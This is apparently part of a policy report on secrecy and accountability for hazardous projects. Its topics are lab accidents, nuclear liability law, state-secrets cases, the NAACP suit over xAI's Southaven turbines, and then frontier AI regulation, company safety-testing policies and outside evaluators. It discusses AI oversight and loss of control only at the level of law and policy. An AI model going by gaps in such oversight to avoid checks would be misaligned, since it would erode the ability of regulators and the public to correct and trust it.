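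If the FBI was right, keeping the public out would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker already had permission to be in the laboratory. Background checks, inspections, and allowing fewer people to handle anthrax would have had a better chance of stopping it.

The government responded by building more laboratories to develop vaccines and defences against another attack. In 2007 Congress's auditor reported that the number of American laboratories at the highest level of containment was rising from 5 before the letters to 15, including at least one still in planning. No federal agency knew how many there were at the next level down. The government justified the new laboratories on national-security grounds, but they also gave more people the skills and materials that the FBI believed Ivins had used.

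Congress tightened oversight with a 2002 law that requires laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government, submit their staff to background checks and admit inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The same law keeps much of the registration data from the public, so that thieves can't use it to find out where the pathogens are stored.

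Inspectors miss some problems. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, at work, and the university did not report the infection, although federal rules required it to. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the case in 2007 by requesting the university's records. The CDC then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid $1 million. To expose the violation, the group needed evidence that someone had fallen ill, but no information about how to grow the bacterium.

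### Live anthrax at the CDC

The CDC had its own accident in June 2014. One of its laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax with a chemical to kill it, checked for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the material to other CDC laboratories with weaker protection. About a week later a worker noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. The treatment might not have killed all the spores, so dozens of employees might have inhaled live ones, but none fell ill.

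The laboratory had no approved written method for making sure that the anthrax was dead, and it used a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done. Secrecy had little to do with the accident. The CDC announced it within a week of discovering it and published a critical report in July. The agency also disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a deadly bird flu virus. Staff knew about that mistake for about six weeks before the CDC's director did, so staff can fail to inform managers even at an agency that is fairly open with the public.

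No one can credit openness for the lack of deaths, because the amounts and circumstances were very different from those at Sverdlovsk. Openness let other laboratories learn that anthrax they believed dead might be alive, but the lesson did not spread fast enough. The Army discovered its own problem in May 2015, after a private laboratory tested a supposedly dead sample from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and found live spores. Dugway had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax for more than ten years, and it had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

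### Keeping out the public or the inspectors

Secrecy can keep the public from learning about an accident even when inspectors have access to the plant, as happened in Erwin, Tennessee. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there at Nuclear Fuel Services, one of the private plants that make the Navy's reactor fuel. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker. The NRC investigated and ordered changes.

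But the NRC was withholding documents about the plant under a policy it had worked out with the Navy's reactor office. The public learned of the leak more than a year later, from a report to Congress. People who lived nearby had missed their chance to request a hearing on the order, and the NRC had to offer them another. The inspectors had dealt with the danger without the public's help, but for a year nobody outside could ask whether they had been strict enough.

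When a project shuts out inspectors as well as the public, as the Soviet army did, nobody independent can order a repair. For the same reason, the DOE's refusals to the DNFSB matter more than the Board's decision to stop posting its weekly reports. Inspectors can examine a weapon's design without publishing it. But the public still needs to watch the inspectors, who may otherwise miss a problem, as at Texas A&M, or be too lenient, as the NRC was at Davis-Besse.

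A secret project can therefore be reasonably safe if its inspectors have clearances and a legal right to enter, and if it publishes its accidents, its releases and the doses people receive. At an AI site, the public could see figures for exhaust, noise and water use, while only inspectors saw the models and training methods. A site may need to keep its chip security secret, but that doesn't justify withholding how much water it takes from a river.

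### Could the government classify AI research?

The government can already classify AI research that it pays for or controls. A company that trains a model under a secret defence contract agrees to the secrecy, and its staff need clearances. But most AI research belongs to private companies and universities, and the executive order on classification does not cover information that the government neither owns nor controls. The government can keep a private patent application secret on security grounds, but a company can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

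Mark and Scher examined whether officials could go further. Both consider classifying AI research sound policy, and Scher co-wrote the proposal for an Off Switch, so their doubts about whether classification is legal carry some weight. They conclude that no federal agency has the authority to do it today. In recent cases the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and secrecy for a whole field of research would surely count as one. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to support his AI order, is a poor substitute for that permission because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence, not to stop people publishing.

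Congress could pass a new law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rule covers private and academic work. That law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts presume that prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The quoted words come from one justice's opinion, not the whole court's, but later judges have used them.

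The born-secret rule has faced this test only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer had pieced the design together without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that a nuclear war would end people's lives and, with them, their right to free speech. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court had ruled on the judge's decision.

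An AI secrecy law would probably be harder to defend than the order against *The Progressive*. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubted that a speculative risk, even of extinction, would justify such a law. The government would have its best chance of suppressing something specific, such as a method for getting a model to design a deadly virus. A paper on making models generally more capable would be much harder to suppress, though people who fear losing control of AI worry most about that kind of research.

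Courts might also treat different parts of a model differently. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People don't use weights to exchange ideas. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a finished model than stop its staff from explaining how they built it.

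Enforcement would be difficult even if the law survived. Someone who learns a secret about nuclear weapons still needs uranium or plutonium to build one, and governments guard both. But anyone with enough chips can use a better AI training method, and an employee can memorize it and take it to a rival. In 2023 a young member of the Air National Guard posted top-secret documents on an internet chat service, even though he had a clearance and knew the penalties.

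The effect on safety would depend on who the law allowed to see secret information. A born-secret rule for AI could stop a university researcher from publishing a flaw in a widely used model, and might stop anyone outside the government from reading METR's redacted report. Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the new agency from the usual public comment on its rules, because AI changes faster than the process allows, but this would leave the public with no say in what became secret. Congress could reduce the danger by giving cleared safety inspectors a right to see everything. It gave the DNFSB much the same right, and the DOE's refusals suggest that a new law should also specify what happens when a department denies access.

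## Who answers for harm

Inspectors with full access sometimes still miss a danger, and then somebody has to answer for the harm. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences such as damages, penalties, dismissal or loss of office. For example, voters in Box Elder County removed two commissioners from office, partly over Stratos. Companies don't stand for election, so the people they harm rely mostly on the law.

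| Instrument | How it works | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | An injured person sues and receives money | The company or its insurer |
| Civil penalty | A court or agency fines a company for breaking the law | The company, usually to the Treasury |
| Citizen suit | Private people sue to enforce a public law | The company, with any penalty usually going to the Treasury |
| Indemnity | The state promises to pay damages the company would owe | Taxpayers |
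| Immunity | A court dismisses a claim even if the company was careless | Nobody, so the injured person bears the loss |
| Later compensation | A legislature sets up a payment scheme, often decades afterwards | Usually taxpayers |

Indemnity and immunity both protect a company, but an injured neighbour still gets paid under an indemnity, whereas immunity may leave her with nothing.

### Insurance for nuclear power plants

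Ordinary law governs liability for harm from most commercial projects, including AI data centers. Nuclear power has special rules because ordinary insurance could not cover a bad accident. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Manufacturers were unwilling to keep building reactors without protection, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. At first the government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance.

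The owners of large commercial reactors now carry that cost themselves, in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million since January 2024 |
| Shared pool, collected only after an accident | The owners of all large reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% if claims and legal costs require it |
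| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors in the pool, the first two layers come to roughly $16.3 billion. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would split the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each reactor. They would need two years to pay, because the law limits each reactor's contribution to about $25 million a year.

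In return for the cap, the owner must give up most of its legal defences after a serious release, so neighbours would not have to prove that anybody was careless. The money is also available quickly. Insurers began paying evacuated families within days of the Three Mile Island accident, and the claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the plant's own insurance.

A much worse accident could exhaust both layers. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since 2011, several times what the American system would provide. Congress has promised only to consider further payments if both layers run out.

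The system is also a fairly weak deterrent for any single owner, because the company that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than the others. But it gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety, which probably makes the industry's self-inspection more effective. Critics call the cap a subsidy. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued it at only about $600,000 a year per reactor, though that figure depends on the estimated chance of a disaster that has never happened in the United States.

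Price-Anderson is also more than a commercial bargain. Congress said it wanted to encourage the industry for the general welfare and "the common defense and security". In 2024 it extended the law to the end of 2065.

No similar law covers harm from AI models. If a reactor powered a data center, Price-Anderson would cover a radiation leak from the reactor but not harm caused by the models. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover, which is much the same problem that reactor makers took to Congress in 1957.

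### Indemnities for the companies that made the bombs

Price-Anderson is more generous to the contractors that run the nuclear weapons plants. They don't have to buy insurance or pay into the pool, because the Department of Energy promises to pay the damages for them. Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident in 2005, and it rises with inflation. The department pays even if the contractor was grossly negligent. It can still fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, a power Congress gave it in 1988.

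Under this arrangement, lawsuits by people who lived near Hanford and Rocky Flats took about 25 years to resolve. Thousands of Hanford's neighbours began suing its former contractors in 1990, after the government opened the site's records. In 2005 a jury awarded two of the first six plaintiffs a total of just over $500,000, and the last claims settled in 2015. The government paid the contractors' lawyers throughout, spending tens of millions of dollars. Landowners near Rocky Flats also sued in 1990 and settled for $375 million in 2016. The government reimbursed the companies for that settlement.

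An indemnity can leave a contractor with little reason to settle quickly, since somebody else pays for the delay. But in this case it also kept money available for 25 years, which helped people whose illnesses took that long to appear. A small company without an indemnity might have gone bankrupt.

### Contractors who follow military specifications

Federal law also bars most claims against the government itself over policy choices, even careless ones. In 1984 a judge awarded damages to ten people with cancer who had lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada, or to their families. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987, ruling that decisions about how to run the tests were policy choices.

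The Supreme Court extended some of that protection to companies in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His family could not sue the Marines because service members generally can't sue over injuries from their service. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the emergency hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury ordered the company to pay $725,000.

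By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it can show all of the following:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the military has to trade safety against combat performance, and that a jury should not undo its choice by holding the contractor liable for carrying it out. He added that contractors would raise their prices to cover the cost of lawsuits. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had repeatedly declined to protect contractors from such suits and that the Court had invented the protection itself.

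The third condition limits the defence and gives a company a reason to report dangers. The defence would be hard to apply to most AI sites, because a company that buys ordinary gas turbines and later sells its model to the Pentagon can't easily say that the Pentagon designed its power plant. It would fit better if the Army drew up detailed plans for a data center on one of its bases. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to let the defence contractors that used to run Hanford use it, because Congress had already set up a different system for nuclear accidents.

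### Lawsuits that secrecy can end

The government can also defeat a claim by withholding the evidence. Under the state-secrets privilege, a court may not use information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, saying that its release would harm national security.

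Two lower courts ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without reading the report. It held that a judge should not insist on seeing a document if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it contains military secrets. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it did show that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families accused the government of fraud and asked the courts to reopen the case. An appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect details of how the bomber worked or what it was doing. That is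 possible, but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have given the widows the page about the heat shields and withheld the rest.

Secrecy ended an environmental case in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). Former workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base in Nevada, and the widows of two others brought citizen suits under the federal hazardous waste law, one against the Air Force and one against the EPA for failing to inspect the base. They said the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches and the smoke had made the workers ill.

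The suits led the EPA to inspect the base in 1995, before they failed. The law would normally have made the inspection's findings public, but President Bill Clinton signed an exemption that September. The exemption covered only the disclosure of classified information, so the rules on burning waste still applied. The Air Force then claimed the state-secrets privilege over nearly everything, including what the waste contained. The appeals court agreed that the case could not continue because its whole subject was a state secret.

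The workers therefore never learned from the court what they had breathed. The Air Force may have had good reason to hide the ingredients, since an expert could use them to work out how a stealth aircraft's coating worked. But nobody outside the government could check whether secrecy was justified for every document, and in *Reynolds* it plainly had not been.

### Paying nuclear workers decades later

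For most of the Cold War, the government also helped its contractors fight claims from sick workers at the weapons plants. It changed course in 2000, when Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. Congress found that officials had put workers at risk without their knowledge, partly out of nonmilitary "fears of adverse publicity, liability, and employee demands for hazardous duty pay".

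The law pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with certain illnesses, including cancers that radiation probably caused. Since 2004, contractors' employees have also been able to claim up to $250,000 for illnesses caused by other toxic substances. Normally the government estimates a worker's radiation dose and calculates whether it was at least as likely as not to have caused the cancer, resolving much of the uncertainty in the worker's favor. If the plant's records are too poor for an estimate, workers with any of 22 kinds of cancer can qualify without one. This exception is sensible because otherwise the government would save money when a plant kept bad records.

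Payments under the law had passed $25 billion by 2025. Many of the workers died before the law existed, although surviving relatives can claim some of the money. The companies and managers responsible pay none of it, so the law helps the injured but gives today's managers little reason to be careful. It also doesn't cover neighbours. A separate 1990 law pays people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, but not those downwind of Hanford.

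### Projects that claim to serve everybody

No comparable law protects a company from liability on the grounds that its project might save humanity. The nearest American example is the law on vaccines, which also benefit many people besides those who buy them. By the mid-1980s lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market, so in 1986 Congress sent most claims over childhood vaccines to a special court. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness, and a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents pays for the awards, which have totaled more than $5 billion. Congress had evidence from decades of use that the vaccines saved lives, whereas a developer who promises that its data center will cure cancer is asking for that benefit to be counted before there is evidence of it.

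The purpose of Musk's satellites doesn't remove liability for the harm they cause either. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite must pay for damage its debris does on the ground in another country, whatever the satellite was for. In 1978 a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada C$3 million.

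### xAI's gas turbines in Southaven

*NAACP v. X.AI*, a lawsuit in Mississippi, is the strongest current test of these rules at an AI site. xAI powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from a gas plant just across the state line in Southaven. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of two legal groups representing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

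The NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that by April there were at least 27, able to generate at least 495 MW, more than half of San Diego's average demand. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 34 times the cap in VoltaGrid's Texas permit. They could also emit 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Under the Clean Air Act, any plant that could emit ten tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant is a major source.

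xAI then added six more large turbines, according to a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. By October the plaintiffs' lawyers put the plant's potential emissions of nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, not measurements of what it has emitted.

xAI had asked the state first. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permits. Each turbine would "remain affixed to a portable unit (i.e., a flatbed trailer)", as DeSoto County News quoted the letter, so the regulator considered them mobile. It also considered them temporary, because they would stay for less than a year. The NAACP replied that a state can't exempt a plant from a federal requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI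 ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

A company that asks its regulator and follows the answer can fairly complain if someone later sues it for doing so. But if Mississippi's interpretation were right, a developer could put a large power station on trailers and run it for months without any of the usual checks. The looser oversight began with this exemption, which rested on a state official's reading of ordinary air rules and came nearly a year before the federal government told the court that the turbines mattered to national security.

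### How neighbours can enforce the Clean Air Act

Congress lets any person sue a polluter "on his own behalf" when regulators don't act (govinfo, *Citizen suits*). The plaintiff generally has to give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. If the state or the EPA then brings its own case and pursues it diligently, the plaintiff can't sue. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026 and sued 60 days later, on April 14. The EPA has brought no case against xAI.

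The NAACP (2026) asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtains permits and to require pollution controls. It also asked for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the Treasury. One violation lasting a year could therefore cost xAI about $45 million. Leaving a site as expensive as New Carlisle idle for a month could waste many times that, so an order to switch off the turbines is probably the greater threat.

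The actual penalty could be much smaller than the maximum. ExxonMobil fought for more than ten years over the penalty in a citizen suit about thousands of days of violations at its complex in Baytown, Texas. The penalty ended up at $14.25 million, compared with a maximum of over $500 million.

People who want compensation have to bring a different kind of claim. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* describes a proposed class action over noise from a power plant that xAI and SpaceX run in a Mississippi suburb. Both companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims.

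### The Justice Department's case for ending the suit

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff and then have the judge dismiss it permanently. The argument in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) has four main steps:

1. The Constitution gives the president, and not private groups, the power to enforce federal law.
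2. That power includes deciding not to enforce a law in a particular case.
3. The NAACP is enforcing federal law, since it seeks penalties payable only to the Treasury.
4. The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and a plaintiff may drop a case at this early stage.

The department concluded that it could end the suit whether or not the NAACP agreed. Step 4 is the weakest, because a plaintiff's normal ability to drop its own claims doesn't mean that one who joins the suit late can drop another plaintiff's.

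The motion also gave the government's reasons for wanting the case to end. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, called the continued operation of xAI's Grok model "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical missions on both secret and top-secret networks. He added that it had helped American forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a military operation called Epic Fury. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

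Even if all of Stanley's claims are true, they don't show that the military needs these turbines to run without permits. xAI could keep running Grok if it obtained the permits or found enough power elsewhere. His warning is strongest about timing, because both options may be slow, and he said that a shortage of energy or computing power would hold back upgrades to the military's version of Grok.

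The department told the judge that none of these reasons should affect her decision. It argued that courts should not review why the government declines to enforce a law. If that is right, officials could end a citizen suit against a laundromat as easily as one against a military supplier, without giving a reason. The national-security justification explains why the department wanted to step in, but the department's legal argument does not depend on it.

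Congress wrote a narrow security exemption into the Clean Air Act. The president may excuse a plant from the limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet them is not available and the exemption serves national security. Trump used this power for dozens of coal plants in 2025. But the exemption doesn't cover nitrogen oxides, so it could not have defeated most of the NAACP's case.

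The day after the Justice Department filed its motion in the air pollution lawsuit against xAI, the EPA was still saying that it was not a party, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. In July the department added the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to correct what *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) called an apparent mistake.

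### The order of October 19

Judge Debra M. Brown said in August that she intended to reject the dismissal. The government appealed on September 18, before she issued a written ruling, and the appeals court refused to pause the case. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that Brown's October 19 order let the EPA's administrator join the suit but held that the Clean Air Act gives him no power to end it.

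The judge's main reason was that Congress had already given the government a way to block a citizen suit, by bringing and pursuing its own case. Requiring real enforcement would make little sense if officials could block a suit just by objecting. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), she found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would allow the government to dismiss a suit on its own.

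Brown also considered an amendment that Congress rejected in 1990. It would have let the EPA take over a citizen's claim for penalties and then end it. She treated this as weak evidence, showing at most that some members believed the EPA lacked that power. She also called the national-security rationale irrelevant to the motion (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*), and the Justice Department had more or less agreed.

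### The government's second attempt and the October 30 ruling

The government tried again on October 23 by filing a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", and repeated most of its earlier reasons. The government has little chance of persuading the judge who rejected the argument four days earlier, but a formal ruling might give it something to appeal.

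A week later Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI otherwise, but she was not bound by its view. Her ruling removed one of xAI's main defences. The regulator's letter could still reduce any penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider a violator's good faith.

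Brown also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She reasoned that citizens sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so they are not using the president's power. Her reasoning also undercuts the government's claim, which rests on much the same reading of the Constitution.

| Question | Position after October 30 |
|---|---|
| May the government join the suit? | Yes |
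| May it end the suit on its own? | No, though its claim of October 23 asks again |
| Do the turbines escape the permit rules as mobile sources? | No |
| May private groups bring such suits under the Constitution? | Yes |
| Did xAI break the law, and what should it pay? | Undecided |
| Must the turbines stop while the case continues? | Undecided |

The last question matters most to people living nearby. Asking a court to dismiss a case can give a company more time even if the court refuses. The NAACP asked for an emergency order on May 6, and Brown scheduled a hearing for August 24, but she had not ruled by late October. By then, a turbine that arrived at the start of August 2025 and stayed would have been there longer than even Mississippi's one-year exemption allows.

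A higher court could also reverse Brown. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* points out that several judges on the appeals court above her raised similar concerns about presidential power when they dissented in the ExxonMobil case. The law firm compares the power the government wants with one it already has under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government. But those people sue partly on the government's behalf, and Congress expressly allowed officials to dismiss their cases but included no such permission in the Clean Air Act.

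The result will affect far more than data centers, because nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that if the NAACP wins, a company will not be able to rely on a regulator's silence or even its written approval. If the government wins, neighbours could still sue over noise or property damage, but they could enforce federal pollution law only when the administration in office did not object.

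## Oversight of the AI systems themselves

If the NAACP wins every point that Judge Brown has left open, xAI will have to control its turbines' exhaust, but the ruling won't change how its Grok model works. The rules on what a model may do are newer and less extensive than the rules on air pollution. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and depend partly on whether a developer sells its model to the public or builds it only for the military.

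### Frontier models as commercial products

The main American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

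However, the developer writes its own plan, and the law does not let any official block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An idle month at New Carlisle might waste about $650 million, so a little over an hour of downtime there would cost as much as the maximum penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

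The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. Congress has not done so.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Its toughest rules for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, because the company has not put it on the market.

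Company safety policies cover part of that gap, since they apply while a model is still in training. A typical policy names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commits the company to tighter safeguards once a model has them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compared how often three companies promised to test their models. The companies set their testing intervals by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. OpenAI would test each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

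The policies were also vague about which results would count as bad. In 2025 xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger action, and Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would put a model in its next risk category. A company can rewrite its policy, although California requires large developers to publish and explain any important change.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on such internal checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. In NPR's *Trump says top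 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he says the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

Nuclear companies inspect one another in a similar way, but the NRC can shut down a plant that ignores the inspectors' advice. No American agency has similar general power over AI models. In August, the White House also agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with leading companies. It kept the text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

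Outside evaluators can still examine an AI company's systems only if the company invites them. METR could publish its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but not most of the evidence behind it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. An evaluator who sits with the engineers every day can notice problems that a visitor would miss, but no law requires Anthropic to let the evaluators stay.

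### When a model is a defence asset

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever builds them. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is each member state's own responsibility and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

The word "exclusively" greatly narrows the exclusion. A French company could build a targeting system for the army without meeting any of the Act's requirements, but if the police later used the same system to watch a demonstration, the Act would apply. Grok's presence on the Pentagon's classified networks doesn't exempt xAI in Europe either, because xAI also offers Grok to the public.

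California has a narrower exception. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer's published plan need not cover what the Pentagon lawfully does with a model. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions.

| Check | Model sold to the public | Model that a government laboratory builds only for defence |
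|---|---|---|
| California's law | Published safety plan and incident reports | Probably none, since a state can't normally regulate federal work |
| EU AI Act | Testing, incident reports and possible withdrawal | None |
| Safety policy | The company writes it | The government writes it |
| Outside evaluators | By invitation | By invitation, and only with clearances |
| Investors | Risk disclosures, if the company sells shares to the public | None |

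A security label therefore has little effect on the oversight of a model that its developer also sells, but a large effect if only the government can use the model.

### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission is the federal government's largest AI programme for science. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the DOE to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research on subjects such as nuclear fusion and new materials.

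The order includes rules on vetting users and protecting classified data, but it gives no outside body authority to check the models. The DOE would judge the safety of a system it had built, while refusing documents to the safety board for its weapons plants. The danger is probably modest so far, because a model that predicts how a metal will crack is far less capable than AGI. The department also depends on private developers for much of the work, and in December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is therefore mostly a slogan, because these developers can sell their models to the public, while the Army did not let its contractors sell atomic bombs.

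In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

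Clayton can see secret intelligence about rival countries, and he once ran the SEC, so he knows something about making companies disclose risks. But Trump did not announce any power for the task force to enter a laboratory or demand a change to a model. Without such powers, it can advise the president about AI companies but can't oversee them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon has more directly affected who sets limits for a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that lets officials keep a supplier out of defence work.

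In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

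The government's concern is reasonable. A commander can't rely on a system that its supplier might alter during an operation, and directing the military is the job of an elected president, not a software company. But a developer's ability to restrict its model is also a safety control. A civilian regulator would want Anthropic to be able to stop Claude from doing something dangerous, yet the appeals court let the Pentagon count much the same ability against the company. Other developers who want defence contracts now have a reason to ask for fewer restrictions.

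The dispute also shows that military importance doesn't always protect a company. In the Southaven case, the Justice Department cited the military's use of Grok when it tried to protect xAI from a lawsuit. Anthropic also made a model that the military wanted, but the Pentagon used a security law against the company.

### The case for a government-led project

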